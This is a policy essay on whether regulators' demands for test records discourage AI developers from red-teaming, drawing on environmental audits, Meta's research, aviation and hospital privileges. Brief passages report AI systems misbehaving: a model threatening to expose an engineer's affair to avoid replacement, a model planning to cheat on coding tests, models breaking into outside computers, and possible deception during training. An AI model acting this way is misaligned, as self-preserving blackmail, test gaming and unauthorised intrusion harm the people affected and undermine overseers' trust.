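Suppose a test costs a developer c = $1 million and has a probability p = 0.2 of finding a serious fault. Fixing the fault would save the developer V = $30 million, but if officials obtain the record, the developer would lose L = $40 million in fines, damages and lost business. Officials obtain the record with probability q. The developer tests only if p(V − qL) > c, which here means 0.2 × (30 − 40q) > 1, or q < 0.625.

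| Probability that officials obtain the record (q) | Expected gain from testing, in $ million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.625 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −1 |
| 1 | −3 |

If disclosure is certain, testing leaves the developer 3 worse off than not testing, so an expected penalty of more than 3 for not testing would make testing worthwhile again. If the authorities caught only half of the developers that skipped the test, the penalty would have to exceed 6.

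The result depends heavily on L, and the example assumes that the record does the same damage even after the developer has fixed the fault. If fixing the fault promptly cut L to 20, the developer would gain 1 by testing even if disclosure were certain. A clean result might also help the developer defend itself. If that were worth 4, testing would be worthwhile at q = 1 without any penalty.

Suspecting a fault can give a developer more or less reason to test, depending on q. At q = 0.5, raising the estimated chance of a fault from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the expected gain from testing from 1 to 4. At q = 1, the same change doubles the expected loss from 3 to 6. Once q passes 0.75, finding a fault costs the developer more than fixing it saves, so the more a developer suspects a fault, the more reason it has not to test.

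The example leaves out how thoroughly the developer tests. Suppose the developer could run a superficial test that costs 0.1 and has only a 0.02 chance of finding the fault. If disclosure is certain, the developer loses 0.3 by running this test and 3 by running the proper one. A penalty of 4 for not testing would then lead the developer to run the superficial test, unless the authorities could tell the two tests apart.

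It also assumes that staff write down everything they find. If they reported results mostly in conversation, q might fall from 1 to 0.3. The engineers would lose some detail, so V might fall to 25. The developer would then gain 1.6 from testing, so it would prefer a poorly documented test to no test.

The example also leaves out harm to other people. If the fault would cost outsiders 100, the test would be worth 25 to society, counting fines and damages as transfers. But at q = 0.7 the developer would lose 0.6 by testing, so it would not test. Making the developer pay for outsiders' losses would raise V and could reverse that decision. The example also omits the value of what regulators learn from the record, which might help them prevent the same fault at another company.

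### Four ways to respond

A developer that fears disclosure can run fewer tests. Most of the economic models describe this response, and it is probably the most dangerous one, because neither the developer nor the regulator can act on results that don't exist, and no later court order can recover them.

A developer that must disclose its test results can also make the tests easier. It might choose attacks that it expects the model to resist, or give the red team two days instead of two weeks. The number of tests may stay the same or rise, so only someone who understands their design would notice. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. In its model, sellers choose whether to take a test with public results, and fewer take it when it is more informative. The least confident seller taking the test benefits from being grouped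 with better ones, and a more informative test is more likely to expose the difference. Sellers in the model cannot choose between tests, but the same incentive would favour a less informative one.

Developers might instead test just as hard but keep fewer and vaguer records. Staff might report a failure by phone, delete transcripts after a week, or write only that "results were mixed". Investigators can still question the testers under oath, although memories fade and some witnesses may refuse to incriminate themselves. The company also loses information, since an engineer who joins next year can't learn from a phone call or a deleted transcript.

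Finally, the developer can route tests through lawyers and claim that the results are privileged. The tests may be as rigorous as before, but fewer people read the results. Unlike skipping a test or deleting a transcript, this approach leaves a report that a court can order the developer to produce if the privilege claim fails.

Developers can combine these responses or switch between them. They might respond to a law requiring a fixed number of tests by choosing easier ones, and to a law requiring detailed reports by giving more of the work to lawyers.

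## Evidence on whether disclosure reduces testing

No published study has measured whether demands for records make AI developers test less. The economic models allow either answer, so the best evidence comes from other industries in which outsiders gained or lost access to companies' internal tests. Among these cases, economists have studied environmental audits most closely. Meta's research on its young users is a more recent case and in some ways more similar to AI testing.

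### How American law protects environmental audits

An environmental audit is a company's own check on whether it is obeying pollution law. Some companies could hardly comply without one. Occidental Petroleum, for example, had to monitor 140,000 points at its Texas plants for leaks (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004, *Big Field, Small Potatoes*). But an audit can produce evidence against the company. In the early 1990s the brewer Coors studied its own emissions, found they were much higher than anyone had assumed, and told Colorado's regulators, who fined it. Business groups then asked for protection.

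The EPA responded in December 1995 with its Audit Policy, which rewards companies for reporting violations they find themselves. A pollution fine usually has one part that takes back what the company saved by breaking the law and another, called the gravity component, that serves as punishment. The EPA waives the gravity component if the company found the violation through systematic auditing, reports it within 21 days, fixes it within 60 days and takes steps to prevent a repeat. If the company found the violation in some other way but meets the other conditions, the EPA cuts the gravity component by 75%. The EPA also generally won't recommend prosecuting the company, and it does not routinely ask for audit reports. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm do not qualify.

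Many states went further. Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, count 26 states with statutes that protect audits. A privilege law lets a company keep its audit report away from regulators and out of court, though usually not if the company failed to fix what it found. An immunity law waives the penalties for violations that the company reports. Twenty states had both, including Michigan, whose *S.B. 728* still lets officials seize a report with a search warrant.

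The privilege laws are a useful test of whether fear of disclosure discourages companies from auditing, because they changed whether officials could read audit results. If it does, companies in states with these laws should audit more.

### Whether protected companies audited more

The most direct evidence is a 1998 survey of environmental managers at 988 factories, run by an organisation that serves state lawmakers. *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws...* (Stoner and Miller, 1999) reports the results for three groups of states: those with privilege and immunity laws, those with only a leniency policy, and those with neither.

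| | Audit law | Audit policy | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories that audited | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| Factories that had audited four years earlier | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Auditing factories that had ever reported a violation they found | 28% | 29% | 29% |
| Non-auditing factories that called fear of disclosure a very important reason | 47% | 36% | 57% |

Factories in states with audit laws were two percentage points less likely to audit than those with no protection. Their auditing had also grown less over four years, by 4 percentage points compared with 7. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the survey could have missed a modest effect. If the three groups were about the same size, the margin of error on the two-point gap would be roughly six points, so audit laws might have raised auditing by as much as four points. Only 41% of the factories took part, and those that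 never audited may have been less willing to answer.

In states with no protection for audits, 57% of the factories that didn't audit said fear of disclosure was a very important reason. But only a fifth of factories there didn't audit, so this group was about 11% of the total. In states with audit laws, the share was about 10%. This share is a rough upper limit on how many more factories better protection could have persuaded to start auditing, and the laws seem to have barely lowered it.

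Stoner and Miller worked for the EPA, which paid for the survey and had opposed privilege laws for a decade, but the EPA did not write the questions or conduct the interviews. Later research by economists also agrees with the main result. In *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, Khanna and Widyawati (2011) studied plants owned by companies in the S&P 500 index. They estimated plants' decisions to audit and their compliance with the Clean Air Act together, since the same managers influence both. State privilege and immunity laws had no statistically significant effect on the decision to audit, but past inspections and the threat of having to pay to clean up toxic sites did. Similarly, 90% of factories in the 1998 survey said a very important reason to audit was to find violations before inspectors did.

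*Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-term Compliance* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2011) found that larger Michigan factories audited more and those with poor compliance records audited less. Economic models predict that companies that suspect bad news will audit less, which matches the second result. But careless managers might also break the rules and neglect audits without considering disclosure at all. The audits had no significant long-run effect on compliance or inspections. Because every factory in the study was in Michigan, it can't show the effect of the state's law.

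This is fairly good evidence that privilege laws did not lead many more companies to start auditing, but weaker evidence that disclosure does no harm. A state law could not stop federal officials from demanding an audit report in a federal case, so companies in those states had only partial protection. The EPA also threatened to take enforcement powers away from states whose laws went too far, and Texas and Michigan amended theirs in 1997. Finally, the survey counted audits but did not measure how thorough they were, so it would have missed any company that kept its yearly audit but told the auditors to skip the oldest pipes.

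### Studies of pollution and self-reporting

More thorough audits might have reduced pollution even though the number of audits did not rise. Two studies looked for such effects, but neither observed the audits themselves.

*Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (Stafford, 2005) followed about 9,500 hazardous-waste facilities from 1992 to 2001. With no audit policy in force, a typical facility had an estimated 21% chance of a detected violation in a year. The federal policy lowered this to 18%, and a state privilege law lowered it further to 15%. Adding immunity raised it to 16%. The federal estimate is shaky because the policy's effect was statistically significant in only two of the EPA's ten regions, and violations rose in one of those two.

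Guerrero and Innes compared toxic emissions across states and industries from 1989 to 2003. Privilege laws were associated with emissions about 8% to 16% lower, depending on the statistical model, while complete immunity was associated with emissions 5% to 12% higher. They argue that both encourage auditing, but immunity also removes much of the penalty for polluting, so companies take less care. This explanation fits the data, but they inferred the extra auditing from the fall in emissions. Khanna and Widyawati, however, found that compliance was significantly worse in states with privilege laws. These studies do not show whether privilege made audits better.

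Other research covers only what companies reported. In May 2000 the EPA said that about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations by October 1999, and cited this as evidence that its policy worked. Pfaff and Sanchirico examined 137 settled cases with about 3,400 self-reported violations and found that 91.5% of the violations were failures to report or keep records, compared with 17% in ordinary enforcement. Three very large cases made up over 40% of the self-reported violations, so the exact percentage depends on a few companies. The average fine, before any reduction, was $5,674 per violation, compared with $17,800 in the EPA's ordinary administrative cases. Fines were also lower for most individual types of violation.

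The way the EPA reduces fines may explain the difference. A company that reports a violation pays only the part of the fine that the EPA doesn't waive, while one that stays silent risks paying the full fine if the EPA finds out anyway. Reporting therefore costs less on average when the chance of detection is greater than the share of the fine that isn't waived. The telephone company GTE, which had failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid, had about 98% of its fine waived, so reporting made sense if the EPA had more than a 2% chance of finding out. A factory that saved a lot of money by not treating its waste water might have only 40% of its fine waived, so it would need to think the chance of detection was above 60% for reporting to make sense.

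A waiver like the EPA's could lead AI developers to file hundreds of reports about late paperwork and very few about dangerous models. The reports would also be a poor measure of how much developers tested. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that many companies may audit and fix problems without telling the EPA, and the case files don't record that success.

Companies that reported their own violations did seem to benefit. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) found that regulators paid less attention to plants that had reported themselves under the Clean Air Act, and that these plants then improved their compliance. A later draft, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found strong evidence of reduced scrutiny and fewer abnormal pollution events only among plants with clean records, so regulators may have been rewarding companies they already trusted.

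It is less clear whether enforcement prompts companies to report. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that plants were more likely to report their own violations after an inspection or prosecution. Stretesky's *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that had reported violations with 551 that had not, and found no evidence that inspections increased reporting. In one campaign, the EPA wrote to 22 small steel mills offering reduced penalties and announcing inspections for the following year, and 12 mills reported violations. The offer and warning together probably helped, but the EPA had no comparison group that received only one of them.

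### Meta's research after the 2021 leak

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied from Facebook (now Meta). On one slide, the company's own researchers wrote that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that this figure covered only girls who already had such problems. In October its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that attacking companies for studying their effects on the world would teach them that it was safer not to look.

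Some evidence suggests that Meta acted on this idea. Within weeks of the leak, it changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects such as children, race and harassment, according to documents that current and former employees gave to Congress in 2025. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, had studied users of Meta's virtual-reality headsets and testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. Their allegations include limits on both doing research and recording it, which have different consequences.

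Savage said that Meta had told researchers not to investigate harm to children in virtual reality, so that it could claim not to know of any. If that is true, the findings don't exist, and no court can order Meta to produce them. But in 2020 Meta ran a study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. It ended the project, according to court filings that became public in November 2025. Meta said the method was flawed. Whatever the reason, it did so a year before the leak, so companies evidently abandon unwelcome research even without one.

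Sattizahn alleged that a manager ordered the recording and notes of an interview deleted after a German teenager told researchers that adults had sexually propositioned his little brother in virtual reality. The documents also show that company lawyers suggested researchers work under legal privilege and avoid words such as "illegal" in their reports. In 2021, Meta closed some internal discussion groups to most staff to prevent leaks. In these cases Meta still did the research, but fewer people could learn from it. A judge ordered Meta to produce four documents about teenagers despite its claim of privilege, which supports part of this account.

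Meta called the employees' claims a false narrative built on selected documents. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, on subjects including young people's safety and well-being. That number makes it unlikely that research stopped, but it doesn't show how many proposals the lawyers rejected or weakened, or how many similar studies the company did before the leak. The public evidence that Meta became more cautious about what it recorded is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did much less research.

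Two juries then found against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors ordered it to pay $375 million for misleading people about children's safety. In Los Angeles, they found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their apps since childhood and awarded her $6 million. Lawyers in both cases relied heavily on Meta's internal research and messages. After the verdicts, some researchers worried that technology companies would conclude it was better not to study their products. The New Mexico case gives reason to doubt that conclusion, because investigators there had also posed as children online and recorded what happened to them, and Meta could not have avoided that evidence by doing less research.

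There is no public data on whether Meta has done less research since the verdicts. Even if it has, the cause would be hard to isolate, because a leak, congressional hearings and thousands of private lawsuits all preceded the verdicts. A confidential demand from a regulator might discourage research much less than the publication of a company's internal slides in a newspaper.

### How far these cases apply to AI

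A factory that breaks a pollution limit is usually liable whether or not it knew, so it gains from an audit that lets it stop the violation before the fine grows. Few laws set an equivalent limit for AI models, so a developer's liability often depends on what it knew or should have known. A test that shows the developer knew of a problem is therefore riskier for it than an audit is for a factory, so the environmental studies probably understate how much disclosure discourages AI developers from testing.

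Inspectors can also measure chimney emissions, which gives factories a strong reason to audit themselves. Officials can similarly test a released chatbot, but not a model that a developer uses only internally. A model that deceives its developers during training might leave no victim to complain. In such cases AI is more like social media, where harm to teenagers is spread over millions of users and the best evidence may be the company's own research.

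How much the market rewards testing depends on who bears the harm. A factory's pollution mostly affects neighbours, who are not its customers. Meta's users bear much of the harm from its products, but they don't pay for them, and many cannot easily tell what caused their distress. An AI developer will lose business if its model gives customers wrong answers, but not necessarily if its test agents break into a stranger's computer. When the harm falls on outsiders, the developer's main reasons to test are conscience, reputation and law, so changes in the law could have a large effect on testing.

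Developers will probably keep running the tests they need to sell their models, whatever officials demand. Companies do not need environmental audits to sell steel, but they kept doing them because the law set clear requirements and inspectors enforced them. The environmental evidence is therefore most reassuring about AI tests that a law or contract requires. Meta did not need its studies of teenagers to sell advertisements, and no specific rule required them. Much the same is true of open-ended searches for deception or manipulation in AI models, which are probably the tests most at risk.

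### What AI developers disclosed before and after the demands

Developers published embarrassing test results well before 2026. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair when told in a fictional scenario that the engineer would replace it. OpenAI reported the same year that one of its models had written down plans to cheat on coding tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published a safety report only weeks later, after criticism. None of these companies disclosed everything. When the FTC's investigation became public, Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, noted that it came amid scrutiny of security incidents that had not been public before.

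The most important disclosures of summer 2026 came before regulators had asked about the incidents. OpenAI could not have kept its break-in secret for long, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion. Anthropic had more choice, since two of its three victims hadn't noticed anything, so its case is the best available test of whether voluntary disclosure leads to trouble with regulators. Within three months of disclosing, Anthropic had received demands from the European Commission and the FTC. A cautious lawyer at another company could easily conclude that Anthropic would have been better off not reading the transcripts.

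Disclosure continued, however. OpenAI published its technical report six days after Alabama issued its subpoena, and by the end of September it had notified 100 outside organisations. Google disclosed its own case in September, when it could already see what was happening to its competitors. In mid-October Curi wrote that disclosures of safety incidents were continuing.

This is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show that developers are testing as much as before. OpenAI had promised its report in July, and the notices concerned things its models had already done. More capable models may also cause more incidents, so disclosures could rise while testing falls. Results published in September mostly come from tests that developers planned before they knew about the demands. Later disclosures will be harder to interpret because the Super Intelligence Force announced a reporting mandate in October,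 and required incident reports are weak evidence of a company's willingness to volunteer them. According to Curi, the Force announced the mandate in response to Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems.

Companies have said little about whether disclosure reduces testing. Anthropic warned investors about disproportionate government scrutiny but did not attribute this to its disclosures. OpenAI has mostly said that it is cooperating. No developer has announced that it is testing less, though one that was would have little reason to say so. The AI Office complains that voluntary disclosure leaves too much out. Some AI-risk researchers have suggested legal protections for developers that share their findings, presumably because they think the present rules discourage sharing.

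### METR and the FTC inquiry

METR depends on developers' consent for much of its access. On 30 September, Capelouto and Gold reported that the FTC was investigating METR and the leading AI companies, and that an FTC official had confirmed this. It is unclear whether the agency suspects METR of breaking the law or mainly wants its records. According to Curi's source, demands to outside AI organisations were still to come in mid-October.

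Capelouto and Gold also reported that the FTC began this investigation before OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face. This timing weakens the argument that the agency is punishing companies for disclosing the July incidents, although its October demands covered security incidents.

The inquiry could still discourage testing by outsiders. If the FTC can get METR's notes, a developer's lawyers may advise it to share less, or to let evaluators view transcripts without taking copies. An evaluator might also write blander reports to avoid a costly dispute over its files. There is no public evidence yet that METR has lost access. The inquiry could have little effect on developers' own testing, since the FTC can demand their records directly, but independent evaluators sometimes find things that a company's own staff miss or would prefer not to look for.

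### What data would measure the effect

A researcher would first need to know how much developers test, and few outsiders know this. Published reports are a poor measure because companies choose what goes into them. Computing records would be better because running a model through thousands of test tasks uses a lot of processing time, and the systems that schedule this work normally log each job even if nobody writes a report about it. A developer could give the totals to a trusted third party without revealing any results.

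Comparing a developer's total tests before and after a subpoena would not show whether the subpoena reduced testing, because testing tends to grow with the business and a serious incident can lead a company to test more. One solution is to compare tests that a developer needs for sales with tests for hidden dangers. Suppose that in the year after a subpoena, a developer's coding tests grow by 50% but its tests for deception grow by only 20%. At a similar developer that received no subpoena, both grow by 50%. The first developer's 30-point gap would suggest that the subpoena discouraged testing for deception. If the second developer's deception tests also grew by only 20%, something else would probably explain the gap, such as a new and cheaper way of testing.

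The estimate would be rough because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and it might miss an industry-wide drop in testing because even developers that have received no demand read the news about those that have. Independent evaluators could help by repeating a sample of each developer's tests. If, after the demands, they more often found serious faults that the developer's own red team had missed, the developer might have made its tests easier. The study should also record how long transcripts are kept and how much testing goes through lawyers because, judging by Meta's case, these may change before the number of tests does.

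## Rules meant to keep developers testing

If fear of disclosure discourages testing, lawmakers can reduce what a developer loses by running a test, or make it run the test regardless. Four kinds of rule do this:

- A privilege keeps the record from officials, private litigants or both.
- A use limit lets an authority see the record but restricts what it may use the record to prove or punish.
- A penalty reduction leaves the record open but charges a company less if it reports a fault and fixes it.
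- A duty to test and keep records makes the company create the evidence whether it wants to or not.

All four already exist, mostly in laws that have nothing to do with AI, and some laws combine them.

### The self-critical analysis privilege

American judges created a privilege for self-criticism in a case about a patient, Frank Bredice, who died at a Washington hospital in 1966. The hospital's accreditation required its staff to hold meetings to review patients' care, according to an opinion in Environmental Law Reporter (1995). Bredice's estate sued and asked for the minutes. In 1970 a federal court refused, because it thought doctors would stop speaking frankly if their words could end up in a malpractice trial.

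Other courts extended the privilege to some companies' reviews of themselves, but it has never worked well against regulators. In the D.C. Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. TRW, Inc* (1980), a credit-reporting company had expected an FTC complaint and sent auditors to check whether its branches were obeying the law. The FTC later subpoenaed the 167 audit reports and replies. The court enforced the subpoena, noting that judges had almost always refused the privilege when a government agency wanted the documents, because the privilege and the investigation both exist to serve the public interest. Congress had also given the FTC access to any documentary evidence of a company under investigation, and the judges did not think they should second-guess that choice. The same reasoning would apply to an FTC demand for a red-team report.

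Private plaintiffs often get past the privilege too. In the Ninth Circuit's *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc* (1992), a ship's officer who had slipped on oil that he said came from a leaking fitting wanted the minutes of the ship's safety committee. The court held that no such privilege covers routine safety reviews before an accident, because companies have plenty of other reasons to do them, such as avoiding lawsuits and attracting customers. Carmakers had kept testing even after an internal cost memo exposed Ford to enormous punitive damages.

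That argument is weaker for models that a developer uses only internally, which have no customers to attract.

The Ninth Circuit thought investigations after an accident were different, because disclosure is more likely to stifle them. OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face break-in would be such an investigation, but OpenAI could not count on the privilege to protect it, even in a private lawsuit. In *Jewell v. Polar Tankers Inc. et al*, a judge later ordered a shipping company to produce its analysis of an accident's causes, and noted that neither the Supreme Court nor the Ninth Circuit had recognised the privilege. California's state courts reject it altogether, because state law does not let judges create privileges.

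### Fair-lending tests

Congress created a narrower privilege in 1996 for lenders that test themselves for discrimination. A bank might, for example, send pairs of testers with similar finances but of different races to apply for the same loan. If the lender corrects any likely violation, neither an agency nor an applicant can obtain the results for use in a case under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

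The detailed rules are in the CFPB's *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, a regulation of the federal consumer-finance agency. They work as follows:

1. The lender must run the test voluntarily and specifically to check its compliance with the Act. A test that the government requires does not qualify.
2. The test must produce new information. Paired testers do this, but a statistical analysis of existing loan files does not.
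3. If the results show that a violation more likely than not occurred, the lender must take steps to fix both the cause and the effects. A judge can read the results privately to check whether it did enough.
4. The lender still has to say whether it ran a test, when, how and on which loans.
5. The lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses any of the results to an agency, an applicant or the public, or uses them to defend itself.
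6. Once a court finds a violation, or the lender admits one, officials and the applicant can use the results to set the penalty or remedy.

A similar rule would fit red-teaming quite well. Attacks on a model produce new information, so they would qualify, while a study of users' old conversations would not. Officials could see whether and how a developer had tested for hacking ability, but not the score. The condition about repairs would be harder to apply. A lender can offer a loan to someone it wrongly rejected, but a developer may not know how to remove a dangerous ability from a model, and experts could disagree about whether a filter was enough.

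The fifth rule would be a bad one to copy. Under it, Anthropic would have lost the privilege when it published what it found in its transcripts. A developer with bad results would have a reason to fix the fault without warning anyone, even though other developers' models might share it.

### Hospital safety reports

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives hospitals much stronger protection. A hospital can send reports and analyses of medical errors to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that studies them and suggests improvements. This material cannot then be obtained through federal, state or local subpoenas, private lawsuits or freedom-of-information requests. Unlike the lending rule, the Act lets hospitals make several kinds of disclosure, including to the Food and Drug Administration, without losing the privilege.

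The protection does not cover patients' medical records or any other original records, and a hospital cannot hide them by sending in copies. Prosecutors can use protected material only if a judge reads it privately and finds that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. The Act also forbids hospitals from punishing staff who report in good faith.

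Courts have disagreed about how far the privilege extends. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida (2017) complained to the US Supreme Court that Florida's highest court had denied the privilege to records that state law required hospitals to keep. The Florida court had also relied on patients' right under the state constitution to see such records. But in a doctor's discrimination suit, the Eleventh Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court covering Florida, held that a document can stay privileged under the same Act even if the hospital also uses it for other purposes, according to Katten's *11th Circuit Rejects Sole Purpose Argument as Basis for Denying Privilege Protections*. An AI law would need to settle both points in advance, because developers must do some tests by law and use most results for ordinary engineering.

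The results after twenty years are disappointing. *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), concluded that the scheme had helped individual hospitals but had not improved safety nationally. Among hospital patients on Medicare, the federal insurance for older people, about 27% suffered some harm in 2008 and 25% in 2018. By 2019, over half of acute-care hospitals worked with a safety organisation, and nearly all of those found it valuable. But some hospitals did not trust the privilege and held back reports, and in 2022 only three organisations that worked with hospitals sent anything to the national database.

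These figures show that a privilege that is strong on paper may not reassure the people it is meant to reassure. They do not prove that the privilege failed, because nobody knows how many errors hospitals would have analysed without it. Inconsistent data formats and the need to report the same event to several bodies also held the scheme back, and no privilege can fix those problems.

Patient advocates told HHS OIG that hospitals may be misusing the privilege, for example by reporting an event only to keep the patient's family from learning about it. The Ninth Circuit had a similar worry about product testing. A plaintiff seeking punitive damages usually has to prove the company knew of the danger, and internal reviews are often the only proof. If AI developers had a privilege like the hospitals', someone injured by a chatbot could still describe the injury but might never learn that the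 red team had predicted it. Other customers would not learn of it either, so they would keep using the model.

A broad privilege hides tests that developers would have run anyway, along with those they would otherwise have skipped. Supporters can reply that a report nobody wrote would not help the victim, but that applies only to the skipped tests. The studies of environmental audits found little sign that privilege laws led companies to start auditing, which suggests that developers might run many of the tests without a privilege.

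### Aviation's voluntary programmes

American aviation relies more on limits on how disclosed information can be used. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns about many mistakes because it has promised not to punish most of them. Three programmes apply this promise in different ways.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send reports to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and NASA removes the names before sharing the information. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* rule, the FAA cannot use a report, or anything derived from it, in enforcement unless it concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA may still act on evidence from another source, but it normally waives the penalty if the violation was inadvertent and the person reported it within ten days.

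The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) lets employees of participating airlines and repair stations report safety problems. A committee with members from the company, the FAA and usually the union reviews each report and decides what to correct. The FAA inspector generally accepts retraining or a warning in place of a penalty. The program excludes crimes, drug or alcohol use, falsified reports and deliberate disregard for safety.

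Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) collects data from aircraft recorders, such as how fast a plane descended before landing. Under the FAA's 2001 rule, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program*, the agency will not use data from an approved programme against the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Airlines typically brief FAA staff on trends every quarter without handing over the data, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*.

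Participation is voluntary, and larger airlines take part more often. According to the FAA's *Voluntary Safety Programs* (2011), 62 of 94 airlines took part in ASAP and 33 in FOQA. Among airlines with more than 15 aircraft, 48 of 56 had at least one of the four voluntary programmes surveyed, compared with 16 of 38 smaller ones. Airlines that stayed out mostly cited their size, the cost or old aircraft. Only one answer about ASAP mentioned data protection or confidentiality, and none about FOQA did. But those airlines already had the FAA's promise, so their answers do not show what would happen without it. The benefit that airlines in ASAP mentioned most often was safety information they could not otherwise have obtained.

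Use limits can also be too generous. AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program* reported that the Transportation Department's inspector general found weak guidance had allowed "potential abuse" of ASAP. The inspector general wanted the FAA to clarify which incidents the program excluded. The FAA's promise also does not bind private plaintiffs. A federal judge gave ASAP reports a limited privilege after a 1995 crash in Colombia, but another judge refused to after a 2006 crash in Kentucky.

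AI developers could not copy all of aviation's reporting system. NASA can hide who sent a report because thousands of crews fly similar planes. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a report that an unreleased model had escaped from a hacking test would almost identify its source. Aviation's programmes also supplement extensive safety rules and routine inspections, which give airlines a strong reason to find faults early. Frontier AI has far fewer such rules and inspections.

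### Reduced penalties and duties to test

The EPA's Audit Policy is the best-known American example of a penalty reduction. A penalty reduction leaves the record available for everyone to use, so it takes much less from victims than a privilege does. It also reassures companies less, because it cannot reduce what they owe in private lawsuits.

A duty to test means developers can't choose to skip it. The AI Act imposes one on developers of the most capable models, but the rules for laboratories that test drugs and chemicals on animals are older and more detailed. In the 1970s, American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the country's largest testing laboratories, had been inventing results. The Food and Drug Administration responded with rules on good laboratory practice. A laboratory must write a protocol before the study starts, keep the raw data for years, and have a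 separate quality unit check the work. Inspectors can visit and compare the final report with the raw data.

The agency does not normally ask for the quality unit's own audit findings, because it wants the unit to be candid. The same approach could work for AI. Officials would see every transcript and score, but the red team's criticism of its own methods would usually stay private so that the team could be candid too.

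Some reporting duties achieve little. In a sample of hospital records, HHS OIG identified 15 harmful events that hospitals had recorded and were required to report to outside authorities, but the hospitals reported only five.

### Proposals for AI

A Texas AI law, in force since January 2026, gives developers a defence against liability if they discover their own violation of it through red-teaming. The defence is narrow because the law mainly punishes developers who build AI with bad intent, for example to encourage self-harm or crime. A company that carelessly released a dangerous model would probably not have violated it. The defence also does not keep the red-team report out of a private lawsuit.

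The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would reward developers for disclosure. It would give them immunity from many lawsuits over AI errors in the work of professionals such as doctors, as long as they published specified information about their models and kept it up to date. Reckless developers would not qualify. The main difficulty is that developers decide how hard to look for faults, so a developer could get immunity by publishing an accurate summary of shallow tests.

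For incident reports, the closest model is a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. It limits regulators' use of a required report as the basis for enforcement, and it keeps the report itself out of court. The underlying records can still be demanded in the usual ways. A company loses these protections if it fails to report and the government has to subpoena the information, which the government can then pass to regulators and prosecutors. California's SB 53 does not limit the state's use of incident reports in this way.

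Proposals to protect outside evaluators mostly address a different threat, which is retaliation by developers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, asked developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts for testing a model's safeguards. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy supported such a safe harbour in 2025. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who meet certain conditions.

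None of this would help METR if the FTC demanded its notes, but a rule in the Patient Safety Act might. Under that rule, nobody can compel a patient safety organisation to hand over information from its safety work if the information is reasonably available from another source. Applied to AI, the rule would make the FTC ask the developer for transcripts before asking an evaluator such as METR. METR's own analysis would need separate protection, since no other source would have it.

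### One report under each rule

Suppose a red team reports in March that a new model can break into hospital networks. Managers read the report, decide that a filter will stop misuse, and release the model in April. In June a criminal gets past the filter and shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. With no special rule, the FTC, the patient's family and a state prosecutor can probably all get the report and use it to show that the developer knew of the danger.

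| Rule | Who could see the report | What they could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege on the hospital model | Nobody outside without the developer's consent, except a prosecutor after a judge's private review | Proving a crime |
| Privilege on the lending model | All three, unless the filter counted as a proper repair | Any purpose |
| Use limit on the aviation model | The FTC, and probably the family and the prosecutor | Safety fixes, private claims and crimes; FTC penalties only if the release was a deliberate violation |
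| Penalty reduction on the EPA model | All three | Any purpose, with no reduction |
| Duty to test and keep records | All three | Any purpose, including proof that the developer did or did not test |

Under the hospital model, the developer would have sent the report to an approved safety body. The FTC could still test the released model, and could demand the release memo if managers had written it for ordinary business. It is less clear whether the FTC could get the raw transcripts. Unlike a medical record, which exists because a patient needed treatment, a red-team transcript exists only because of the test, so developers would argue that transcripts were privileged too unless the law defined them as original records.

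Under the lending model, the parties would mostly argue about the filter. If the red team had already gotten past it in March, a judge would probably find that the developer had corrected nothing. If the filter had passed a serious test and failed only against a new attack, the developer would have a good case for keeping the report out of the FTC's investigation. The family might still get the report, because the lending privilege applies only to cases under one federal statute.

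The use limit offers the best chance of preventing the death, provided the regulator receives the report in March. The regulator could then object before the release, even though it had promised not to fine the developer for the test result. After the death, the FTC would argue that managers who read the report and released the model anyway had acted deliberately. The developer would answer that they had honestly trusted the filter. The law would have to define "deliberate" as either intending the harm or only knowing about the risk, because developers cannot rely on a promise with such a vague exclusion.

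The EPA model would not reduce this developer's penalty, because the developer did not report the fault within 21 days or fix it, and serious harm rules out a reduction anyway. Under a duty to test, the report would help show that the developer had met that duty, but it would also be strong evidence that the developer had breached any separate duty to reduce the risks it found.

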